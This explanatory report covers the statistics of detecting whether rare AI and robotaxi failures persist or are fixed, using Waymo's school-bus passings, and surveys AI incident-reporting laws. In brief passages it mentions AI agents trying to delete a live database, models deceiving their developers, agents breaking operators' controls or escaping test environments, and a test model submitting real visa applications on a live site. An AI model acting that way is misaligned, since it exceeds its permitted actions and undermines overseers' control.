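The standard deviation is √m, so chance typically moves an expected count of 100 by 10% and an expected count of 10 by 32%. An analyst who has recorded a count can work backwards to the range of expected values that could plausibly have produced it:

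| Incidents recorded | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |
| 1,000 | 939 to 1,064 |

These intervals are too narrow if failures come in batches. If each software fault makes taxis pass five buses before anyone notices, the variance is five times as large, and an analyst needs five times as many incidents for the same precision.

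More exposure helps only if it brings more events. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) describes simulations of tests for whether a rare outcome is related to another variable. When the number of rare events stayed fixed, a larger sample didn't make the tests better at detecting a real relationship. With 500 events, every test detected it every time. Waymo makes a similar point about its 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human drivers in the comparison have covered 100 million miles, adding billions more barely narrows the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes.

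An analyst can compare two periods by taking the total number of events as given and asking how they divide between the periods. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) shows that this turns the comparison into a coin-toss problem. The taxis drove two thirds of their miles in the second year, so if the rate had not changed, each of the 26 bus passings would have had a two-thirds chance of falling in that year. The expected number in the second year was therefore 17.3, and the actual number was 16. The 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of 66% to a rise of 97%.

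Showing that bus passings are a slow-to-fix category takes less data, because the definition only compares rates of decline. Scrapes fell from 90 to 40, and bus passings became 3.6 times as common relative to them, with an interval of roughly 1.5 to 8.6. The company can't tell whether its taxis have got any better at stopping for buses, but it can be fairly sure that they have improved less at this than at avoiding parked cars. Mileage cancels out of the comparison, so outsiders could make it without knowing how far the taxis drove.

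### When nothing has happened

Even if a category has no incidents, we can estimate an upper limit on its rate. If each of n exposures carries an independent risk p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a complication.

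In the second year, the taxis passed one in every thousand stopped buses they met. If they met 1,000 buses after a software update and stopped for all of them, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 3 per thousand, three times the old rate. The taxis would need to meet 3,000 buses without a failure for the company to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen, and 6,000 for it to be equally confident that the rate had at least halved.

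Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.35 crashes per million miles for Waymo, which is above the human rate of 0.22. A fleet with the human crash rate would have had about a 15% chance of recording no such crashes over that distance.

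Across all five cities, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, so few people would conclude that they might be worse than human drivers in Atlanta. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* for building such knowledge into the estimate. They also warn that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can distort later calculations. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations without a failure in any of 50 categories. The upper limit for each category is 3 failures per million conversations, so the 50 limits add up to 150, but the upper limit for all categories together is also 3.

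### How many incidents a decline takes

Suppose exposure is the same in two years and the true rate in the second is r times that in the first. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the expected number of incidents in the first year has to be about

m₁ = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the test's *power*.

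| Half-life of the category | Fall in one year | Incidents needed in year 1 | Incidents in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 20 | 5 |
| 1 year | 50% | 49 | 24 |
| 2 years | 29% | 158 | 112 |
| 5 years | 13% | 880 | 760 |
| 10 years | 7% | 3,400 | 3,200 |

When a failure's half-life is long, doubling it roughly quadruples the number of incidents needed to detect the decline. Road safety studies need similarly large amounts of data. Sparks, Horosko and Smith, in *Safety Experience of Large Trucks*, found that detecting a difference of 10% to 20% between the accident rates of two types of truck would take one to two billion vehicle-kilometres. FHWA, the US federal highway agency, advises researchers to estimate before a study how large a change their data could reveal.

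Declines are hardest to detect in categories that are slow to fix and rare from the start. Category C in the chatbot example, dangerous medical advice, had a half-life of five years and caused 10 incidents in its first year. If usage stayed constant, a test after one more year would have about a 6% chance of detecting the decline, hardly more than its 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the rate had halved, the test would miss the decline about three times in four.

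An analyst will therefore probably find "no significant change" in such a category whether or not its repairs work. To claim that a category isn't improving, an analyst has to show that the confidence interval excludes a worthwhile improvement. With 10 incidents in each of two equal years, the interval for the second year's rate runs from 0.37 to 2.7 times the first year's, so the rate could have halved. With 100 incidents in each year, the interval runs from 0.75 to 1.33, which rules out a halving.

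Researchers have confused the two claims, and this has had consequences. A 2018 presentation from UTTRI, the University of Toronto's transport research institute, compares two studies of the same neighbourhood slow zones. One estimated 6% fewer casualties, with an interval from 11% more to 23% fewer, and reported no significant reduction. The other estimated 9% fewer, with an interval from 1% to 17% fewer, and called the zones effective. The estimates are close, and the conclusions differ mainly because one interval includes zero. The blog of Cadence, a chip-design software company, gives a worse example. When American states began to let drivers turn right on red, the early studies of pedestrian and bicycle accidents were so small that even a doubling of accidents was not statistically significant.

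Waiting makes a slow decline easier to detect. After five years at constant use, C's rate has halved, so 49 incidents in the first year would be enough to detect the decline by comparing that year with the sixth. Fitting a trend to all six years lowers the number needed to about 33. Growing use also helps. If use doubles every year, as in the earlier example, the chance of detecting C's decline is about 30% after three years, 64% after four and 94% after five, by which time 362 people have received dangerous advice.

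Public databases rarely contain this many cases of one kind. The software that Mengesha and colleagues use to search the AI Incident Database reports no trend if either period has fewer than three matching incidents. That threshold is low, since the software could still report an increase from three incidents to four. On chatbots and self-harm, the database has only two individual cases from 2024 and six from 2025. If cases were equally likely in both years, eight of them would split at least that unevenly 29% of the time.

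### How many miles a safety claim takes

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, and Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. The last column of the table assumes 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the cars should demonstrate | Miles needed | Time needed |
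|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than the human one, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Their own death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 518 years |

The first figure comes from the rule of three, and the second is the distance over which 96 deaths would be expected. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public used them.

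Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown far beyond 100 cars. A fleet of 100 would drive 22 million miles a year, whereas Waymo's cars drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026. The difference from human drivers is also much larger than 20%, at least for injuries. By their calculation, detecting a 20% difference in injuries would take 161 million miles. Waymo has had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million miles, which is too large a difference to be explained by chance.

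Deaths are still too rare for a comparison, and Waymo doesn't report them separately for that reason. If its cars had 80% fewer deaths than Kalra and Paddock's human benchmark, an exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million miles for 80% power. At the pace of early 2026, the fleet would reach that distance around the start of 2028. (Waymo's own comparison would use local death rates, which would change the figure.)

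Detecting a trend within one type of crash takes more data than comparing its rate with that of human drivers. If a type's rate halved between the first and second halves of Waymo's mileage, detecting the drop reliably would take about 73 crashes of that type in total. Only front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88, exceed that number. Waymo combines all software versions in its results because splitting the miles would reduce statistical power, but it expects to examine shorter periods as mileage grows.

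One objection to Kalra and Paddock is that they treat miles driven as the only evidence of safety. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that nobody would build a self-driving car without taking many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, and that the answer depends heavily on the earlier confidence. That confidence can also be misplaced for slow-to-fix failures. For example, an engineer who trusts a repair because the last ten worked is relying on experience with failures that were easier to fix.

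### Getting more from few incidents

An analyst can measure the exposure between one incident and the next instead of counting incidents per year. If the rate λ is constant, a gap longer than t has probability e^(−λt). At the taxis' first-year rate of one passed bus per million miles, about 5% of gaps would be longer than 3 million miles, so a gap that long suggests an improvement without waiting for the year to end. But among 16 gaps, about one will be that long by chance. The method also requires exact mileage and prompt reports, because a late report makes the latest gap look too long.

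Gaps are also a misleading measure of progress. Waymo quotes an example in which one car goes 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

Pooling data from five taxi companies with 10 bus passings each gives a total of 50, enough to detect a halving, but it assumes that their rates change in similar ways. If four companies halve their rate and the fifth doesn't improve, the total falls from 50 to 30, and this 40% improvement hides the fifth company's persistent failure. Analysts should calculate the change within each company before combining the results, and check whether the companies differ more than chance would explain.

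Hierarchical models are a compromise between pooling all the data and treating each system or category separately. The model estimates how much trends usually vary, then pulls each trend towards the average, more strongly if that trend rests on few incidents. It assumes that nothing known in advance sets one category apart from the others.

That assumption is risky here because a slow-to-fix category differs from the others by definition. Suppose the incident rates for a chatbot's failure categories typically halve in a year, and nearly all fall by between 10% and 72%. One category has 10 incidents in each of two years with equal use. A hierarchical model would estimate that its rate fell by about 38%, even though the count didn't change. With 100 incidents in each year, it would estimate a fall of 12%. The 38% estimate may be the best single guess, but the improvement it shows comes entirely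 from the other categories' data. An analyst should publish the raw counts alongside the estimate and let the model use a different average for categories with known obstacles, such as hostile users.

Hierarchical models also do not remove the need for data. *Planning sample sizes for before-after accident comparisons* (2012) reports that road safety studies need samples of about the same size whether or not researchers use full Bayesian models, a family that includes many hierarchical models.

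A change-point test looks for an abrupt drop in a rate when the date of the drop is unknown. It tries every possible date and picks the one that best separates a high rate from a low one. Trying many dates makes a clear split more likely to turn up by chance, so the test has to allow for the search. One way is to scatter the same number of incidents at random over the same exposure thousands of times and count how often the best split is at least as clear as the real one. These tests usually assume a constant rate before and after the change. They suit a failure that a single release removed, but a category with a half-life of five years declines gradually and has no change date, though the test may produce one anyway.

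### Watching 50 categories at once

Suppose a company tracks 50 categories of failure and none of them changes. With a 5% test for each, it should expect 2.5 significant results, half of them apparent improvements. The chance of at least one false improvement is

1 − 0.975⁵⁰ = 72%

Looking for large changes instead of running the tests is worse. If each category should produce 10 incidents a year, about three of the 50 will record five or fewer by chance, and about four will record 15 or more. A press release could accurately list three kinds of failure that had apparently halved. The four categories with high counts will probably record fewer incidents next year even if nothing is fixed.

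The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each category has to pass at 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false result below 5%, but detecting a halving then takes about 107 incidents in the first year instead of 49. A company that can tolerate some false leads can instead limit the expected proportion of false results among those it reports. It can also name a few categories in advance, such as the most dangerous, and test only those at the usual level.

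All these corrections guard against false improvements but make real ones easier to miss. If incidents in all 50 categories really halved, from 10 to 5 each, ordinary tests would detect about 12 of the declines, and it would be wrong to call the other 38 categories persistent.

### Near misses as a substitute

A taxi company can't wait until its cars have hit 49 children to find out whether a repair works. It can count near misses instead, which are more frequent, and this makes sense if a fixed proportion of them lead to harm.

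Herbert Heinrich studied accidents at about 1,500 organisations. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he concluded in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in proportion.

*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* tests this with records from seven multinational companies. Minor injuries outnumbered serious ones at all seven, but the ratio varied. The researchers then judged from written accounts whether each case had killed or seriously injured someone, or realistically could have. In a sample of 55 cases that met this description, 42% involved a breakdown in rules meant to save lives, compared with none of 35 cases that did not meet it. Other human factors explained 11% of the first group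 and 74% of the second.

Part of this difference may come from the method. If a fall counts as potentially fatal because of its height, failures in the rules for working at height will inevitably be more common in the potentially fatal group. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents* avoids this problem because it sorts 99 serious accidents by whether anyone actually died. The 20 fatal accidents also differed from the rest in type and contributing factors, though 20 is a small sample for this comparison.

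Safety professionals still disagree about Heinrich. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes the safety consultant Michael Taubitz, who calls Heinrich's views a "constraint" on people trying to prevent rare, severe accidents, and the trainer Bob LoMastro, who thinks the critics take Heinrich too literally. According to *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015), Heinrich wanted to show that people can learn from minor accidents how to prevent serious ones. For that to be true, some minor accidents must resemble serious ones, but the ratio between them doesn't have to be fixed.

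The research at the seven companies supports this weaker claim. On average, 21% of reported cases could have been fatal or caused serious injury, with a range of 10% to 36% between companies. Reviewers agreed on which cases these were more than 90% of the time. An injury log has the same entry for a worker who breaks a foot by stepping on a rock and one whose foot is run over by a forklift, but only the second came close to being killed. The researchers recommend counting the dangerous cases separately.

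The taxi company could do the same. Suppose its cars pass 500 stopped buses in a year, 450 with nobody near the road and 50 with a child about to cross. An update cuts the first group to 100 and leaves the second at 50. The total falls by 70%, but the danger to children hasn't changed. Counting the second group separately would show this, and 50 cases are just enough to detect a halving.

For AI agents, the number of recorded near misses also depends on the agent's safeguards. Suppose an agent tries to delete a live database 40 times a year, and its permissions block 20 of the attempts. If the company tightens the permissions so that they block 38, recorded near misses almost double while harmful deletions fall from 20 to 2. The agent's behaviour has not improved, because it still makes 40 attempts. To see whether it improves, the company has to count every attempt, blocked or not.

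## How can one tell whether a fix has worked?

On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing a software update to stop its driverless taxis from passing stopped school buses. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Waymo and its critics can both cite real evidence, because many things besides a repair affect the number of incidents that follow it.

The quantity in dispute is *fix effectiveness*, the fraction of a category's rate that a corrective change removes. If the rate was r₁ before the change and r₂ after it, and nothing else affected it, then

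fix effectiveness = 1 − r₂/r₁

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while children were getting off. That month the television station WXIA broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA learned of the event from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

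The school district of Austin, Texas, had recorded many more. All 519 of its buses have carried cameras since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo refused.

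By then Waymo had found a cause, which it explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo released the repair in stages from 5 to 17 November. A week later, NHTSA still didn't know whether a fix existed, since Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo by email whether there was one. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the repaired software.

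The five violations that the district complained of after Waymo had promised a solution don't show whether the completed update worked, because they happened before the rollout ended on 17 November. News reports are unclear about this timing. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* mentions the violations right after the completion date, while Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that they followed "an earlier software update". According to the district's letter, they came after Waymo had prematurely assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. The rollout only began that day. The district's 19 videos, which include all five violations, run only to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving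 Waymo vehicles*.

Later violations can show whether a fix has worked. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* reports that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. Early that month the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars, but the violations continued. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists three more in December and one on 12 January 2026, which brought the total to 24.

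The January violation happened differently, according to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was driving towards the bus and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five ordinary cars also passed the bus.

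Another violation followed on 14 January. The NTSB later added one from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026).

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had completed the update. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars and will assess the remedy and the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

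### Did the update work?

Crash statistics can't show whether the fix worked. Waymo reports no collisions from the fault, and its overall crash record remained far better than human drivers'. Deaths near school buses are rare even when humans are driving. FOX 7 Austin quotes NHTSA's count of 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses nationwide from 2014 to 2023. Yet in Austin alone, drivers used to pass stopped buses illegally 10,000 to 12,000 times a year.

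The cameras on the buses revealed the pattern. They are the main reason the reports come from Austin, as Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. In Atlanta, where the schools recorded six violations, somebody has to see the violation happen. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, roughly estimates that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo believes that the November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. To decide between them, we would need to know how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped bus. NHTSA requested this number for every car in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but even the number of incidents is withheld from its public summary of the new query.

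For Austin, school weeks are a rough substitute, since few school buses run in the holidays. The table uses approximate numbers of school weeks:

| Period | Known violations in Austin | School weeks | Violations per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| 18 November 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 15 January to 31 March 2026 | at least 1 | 10 | at least 0.1 |
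| April to early November 2026 | no citations, according to Waymo | 20 | 0 |

In the two months after the update, the rate was about a fifth lower than before. With so few events, the true change could be anything from a 74% fall to a doubling. In January, Waymo cited "material improvement", which may have been right, but the Austin record wasn't enough to confirm it.

The period since March is more informative. At the old rate, Austin's cameras would have caught about 30 violations in 20 school weeks. If they caught none, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.15 a week, at least 90% lower than in autumn 2025. Counting the summer holidays would lengthen the period to about 32 weeks and make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

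This calculation relies on Waymo's statement and assumes that the cars still meet as many buses in Austin as before. If Waymo had agreed to keep its cars off the road while the buses run, violations would have dropped to almost nothing without any repair. That would have protected the children, but the drop would not have shown whether the software was fixed.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, answered concerns raised during a Senate hearing by saying that the company was developing further fixes and had already added some of them, according to a Verge article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026). If he is correct, the November update probably wasn't the only cause of the improvement. The Austin figures are consistent with this, since the rate seems to have dropped some time after mid-January.

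NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update doesn't prove that the update failed, because the period after it was much longer. There were about 13 school weeks between the start of term and the end of the rollout, and about 35 between then and the new query. Suppose NHTSA had counted 20 incidents before the update and 30 after it. The rate per school week would have fallen by 44%. If the cars also met twice as many buses per week because the fleet had grown, the rate per bus would have fallen by 72%. Waymo's mileage roughly doubled, from two million miles a week in October 2025 to nearly four million in the first half of 2026. However, the query covers only about three quarters of Waymo's cars (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*), so exposure among those cars may have grown less.

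NHTSA's finding also suggests that many incidents never became public. If its count includes all 19 early violations in Austin, at least 20 incidents followed the update, yet only seven appear in the table. Citations are a poor measure of incidents because several people have to act before Waymo receives one. In Austin, a contractor's software picks out suspected violations from the camera footage, the contractor's staff discard doubtful cases, and the school police decide whether to mail a citation. Where buses have no cameras, this process can't start. The first known case of the fault, which Waymo's own monitoring found, led to no citation. The company could therefore go for months without a citation while its cars kept passing buses in other cities.

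### How much of a category can a fix remove?

Larry Crow, a statistician at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), developed models for this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. The first is a statistical version of Duane's straight line and describes how failure rates fall during testing. A later one predicts what a set of repairs will achieve.

Crow divides the causes of failure into A modes and B modes. Engineers leave A modes alone, usually because a repair would cost too much, and correct B modes once they have seen them. A repair seldom removes a B mode completely, and planners often assume an average fix effectiveness of about 0.7. The expected failure rate after the repairs is

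λ_A + Σ (1 − dᵢ)λᵢ + d̄h

Here λ_A is the observed rate of failures from A modes, λᵢ is the observed rate for B mode i, and dᵢ is the effectiveness of its repair. The average effectiveness is d̄, and h is the rate at which new B modes are appearing when the observation period ends.

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis passes 20 stopped school buses in 10 million miles. In five cases a parked lorry hid the bus's lights. The company decides to live with these, because cars that waited behind every lorry would block the road. The other 15 cases have six different causes, and the company's repairs remove 70% of each. By the end of the period, new causes are turning up at a rate of three per 10 million miles. The expected number of buses passed in the next 10 million miles is

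5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 3 = 11.6

Each repair is 70% effective, but the category shrinks by only 42%. Some of the six causes appeared only by chance and might not have come back for years, so repairing them prevents fewer failures than the count suggests. The last term corrects for this. Other causes have yet to appear. Even if the company finds every B mode and repairs each with the same 70% effectiveness, the fleet will still pass 9.5 buses per 10 million miles.

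Waymo's recall may have had a similar limit. The company linked 12 citations to the recalled fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the Austin district alone counted 19 violations by mid-November. If the other seven had different causes, a perfect repair would have prevented at most 63% of Austin's violations. The fault may have caused some of those seven too, but the district's count starts on 19 August, more than a month before the first known case of the fault, so the earliest violations probably had another cause.

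The remote worker's wrong answer shows how a failure can recur after one of its causes is fixed. The November update made the cars prioritise waiting for a school bus over getting out of its way, but it couldn't stop a person from misreading the scene. Better training or a clearer video feed might help the worker, and a car that recognised the lights reliably wouldn't need the worker's answer. NHTSA had requested details of the remote workers' role in December, a month before this incident.

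A very effective repair can also leave the number of incidents nearly unchanged if the fleet grows. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a year and passes two stopped buses per million miles. A repair removes 70% of this rate, and the mileage triples:

before: 10 × 2.0 = 20 buses passed

after: 30 × 0.6 = 18 buses passed

If a fix cuts the rate of failures per mile by 70% while mileage triples, the count is still at 90% of its old level. Parents would notice almost no difference, while the company could correctly advertise a 70% improvement. If exposure grows by a factor of g, a fix has to remove more than 1 − 1/g of the rate before the count falls. That is two thirds when mileage triples and 80% when it grows fivefold. Claims Journal has reported that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars.

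### Why a fix can look better or worse than it is

Companies often order a repair after a bad month, and a better month usually follows whether or not the repair works. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Suppose a category averages 10 incidents a month, and the company steps in whenever a month has 15 or more. The months that prompt a repair then average about 16 incidents and the months after them average 10, so a useless repair will seem to have removed 38% of the incidents.

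A low repeat rate can be weak evidence that a fix worked, as Austin's school bus tickets show. According to the school police, about 98% of the people who received a ticket for passing a bus in the first semester didn't get a second one, and Koopman takes this as a sign that cameras improve human driving. But if 7,000 violations a year were spread at random over 700,000 drivers, 99% of those with a ticket would avoid another that year even if the fine had no effect on their driving. The drop in violations from at least 10,000 a year to just over 7,000 is better evidence for the cameras. The police also compare these drivers with Waymo, which got 24 tickets, but a whole fleet meets far more buses than one driver does.

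An analyst can reduce the problem by leaving the bad month out of the baseline. The problem is less of a concern in Waymo's case because the engineers found a specific fault that explained the increase. A staged rollout allows a stronger test because cars with the old and new software drive the same streets on the same days. Five violations happened in Austin during Waymo's rollout. Suppose cars with the new software accounted for half of the encounters with buses, and all five violations involved the old software. If the update had no effect, the chance of that result would be only one in 32. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version in each incident, so the agency may be able to make this comparison.

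After a recall, people also look harder for the failure. The company searches its driving logs, parents film the cars, and reporters follow up complaints they might have ignored. As with publicity after a lawsuit, the recorded count can stay level or rise even though the repair worked. NHTSA's count may be partly inflated by this, because the agency asked for every incident Waymo knew about, with or without a citation. Austin's figures are more reliable in this respect, since its buses had the same cameras before and after the update.

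A failure can also return under another label. Waymo's recall describes a car that slows or stops for a school bus and then moves off too early because its software has determined that the car is in the way. By that description, the violation of 12 January was a new problem, and the repair may have worked. NHTSA's questions are broader and cover any case in which a car passes a school bus while its stop arm is out. Engineers need the narrow definition to check a particular repair, but a regulator needs the broad one, because otherwise the company could close one defect after another while its cars passed as many buses as ever.

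New releases can undo old repairs. The school bus fault arose similarly: features meant to keep cars from blocking buses caused it only after engineers changed another part of the software. Koopman argues that if the failures were new in autumn 2025, the millions of miles driven on earlier software had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses. Miles driven after a repair may likewise be a poor guide to how the cars will behave after the next release.

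The usual precaution is to turn every known failure into a test and run all the tests before each release. This can catch an old failure that returns, but it is much less likely to find a new cause. Tests with real buses are also useful, but they are too short to establish a low failure rate.

A single recurrence proves that a fix didn't eliminate a failure, but measuring how much the fix reduced the failure rate takes far more data. If a fleet used to pass one in every thousand stopped buses, then by the rule of three, confirming a 70% reduction takes 10,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet that meets 16,000 stopped buses a year needs seven and a half months to reach that number, and by then it will probably be running different software.

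## Would current reporting rules reveal a failure that persists?

To tell whether a failure persists, a regulator needs to know how often it happens, how many times it could have happened, and whether a new case repeats an earlier failure. Most laws on AI incidents are meant instead to alert an authority soon after something serious happens. The table compares the main regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

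| Regime | What triggers a report? | Are near misses included? | Is exposure collected? | Are repeat failures linked? | Are figures by category published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Death, serious harm, major disruption or a breach of fundamental rights | No | No | No | No duty |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models (Article 55 and code of practice) | The same | Only as background to a serious incident | No | Partly, under the code | No duty |
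| California, SB 53 | Death or injury in certain cases, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Only the deception | No | No | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same as California | Only the deception | No | No | No duty to disclose reports |
| US crash order for automated vehicles | A crash above set limits | No | No | Only if the regulator investigates | Yes, crash by crash |
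| US federal practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | An AI agent breaks its operator's controls unprompted | Yes | No duty | Companies should analyse causes | No duty |

None of these regimes obliges companies to report exposure, so none can produce a failure rate on its own.

### The European rules

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its reporting deadlines, as described by Sidhu and colleagues, are 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The duty has hardly begun in practice, because in 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. They now apply to most of these systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

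One part of the definition could cover a failure that is frequent but moderate. Harm to health or property has to be serious, but any infringement of the EU's fundamental-rights obligations counts. Recruitment software that keeps unlawfully rejecting women could therefore generate many reports, but only if someone recognises the infringement, and rejected applicants seldom know why they were rejected.

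Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which says that a report on a serious incident should describe any related patterns the company has noticed, including data on near misses. This is the closest any of these laws comes to linking repeat failures, but the code calls for describing a pattern only when there is a serious incident to report.

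Companies will often have better data than they report. The Act and the code require them to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how to analyse the results. Reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, while those on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. If the same recruitment software causes three infringements in each of ten countries, each country's authority may see three isolated cases.

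### The American rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of the most advanced models. It covers four kinds of event: access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury; loss of control that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a thousand separate injuries from the same bad advice would not qualify.

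Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. These summaries could become a useful data series if enough incidents qualify.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition. Companies will therefore have to report incidents sooner in these states, but they won't have to report more of them.

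The crash order for automated vehicles is the best of these regimes for outsiders, because NHTSA publishes data on individual crashes that anyone can sort by type. But the order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and its reporting threshold changed in 2025, so counts of minor crashes before and after the change aren't comparable. It also doesn't cover failures that cause no crash, and NHTSA began to link Waymo's school bus cases only when it opened a defect investigation.

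### The federal steps of October 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's new AI task force responded by telling developers to disclose such incidents immediately.

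The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's preferred term for AI. It presented disclosure as a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

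Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to The Next Web's *Trump's AI task force starts work* (2026). A month later, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, but The Next Web's *Donald Trump's AI task force takes on the hacks* (2026) mentions no finished standards. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, includes reporting in its full title (*Congress moves at tech pace*). At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report an AI agent's escape from a test environment.

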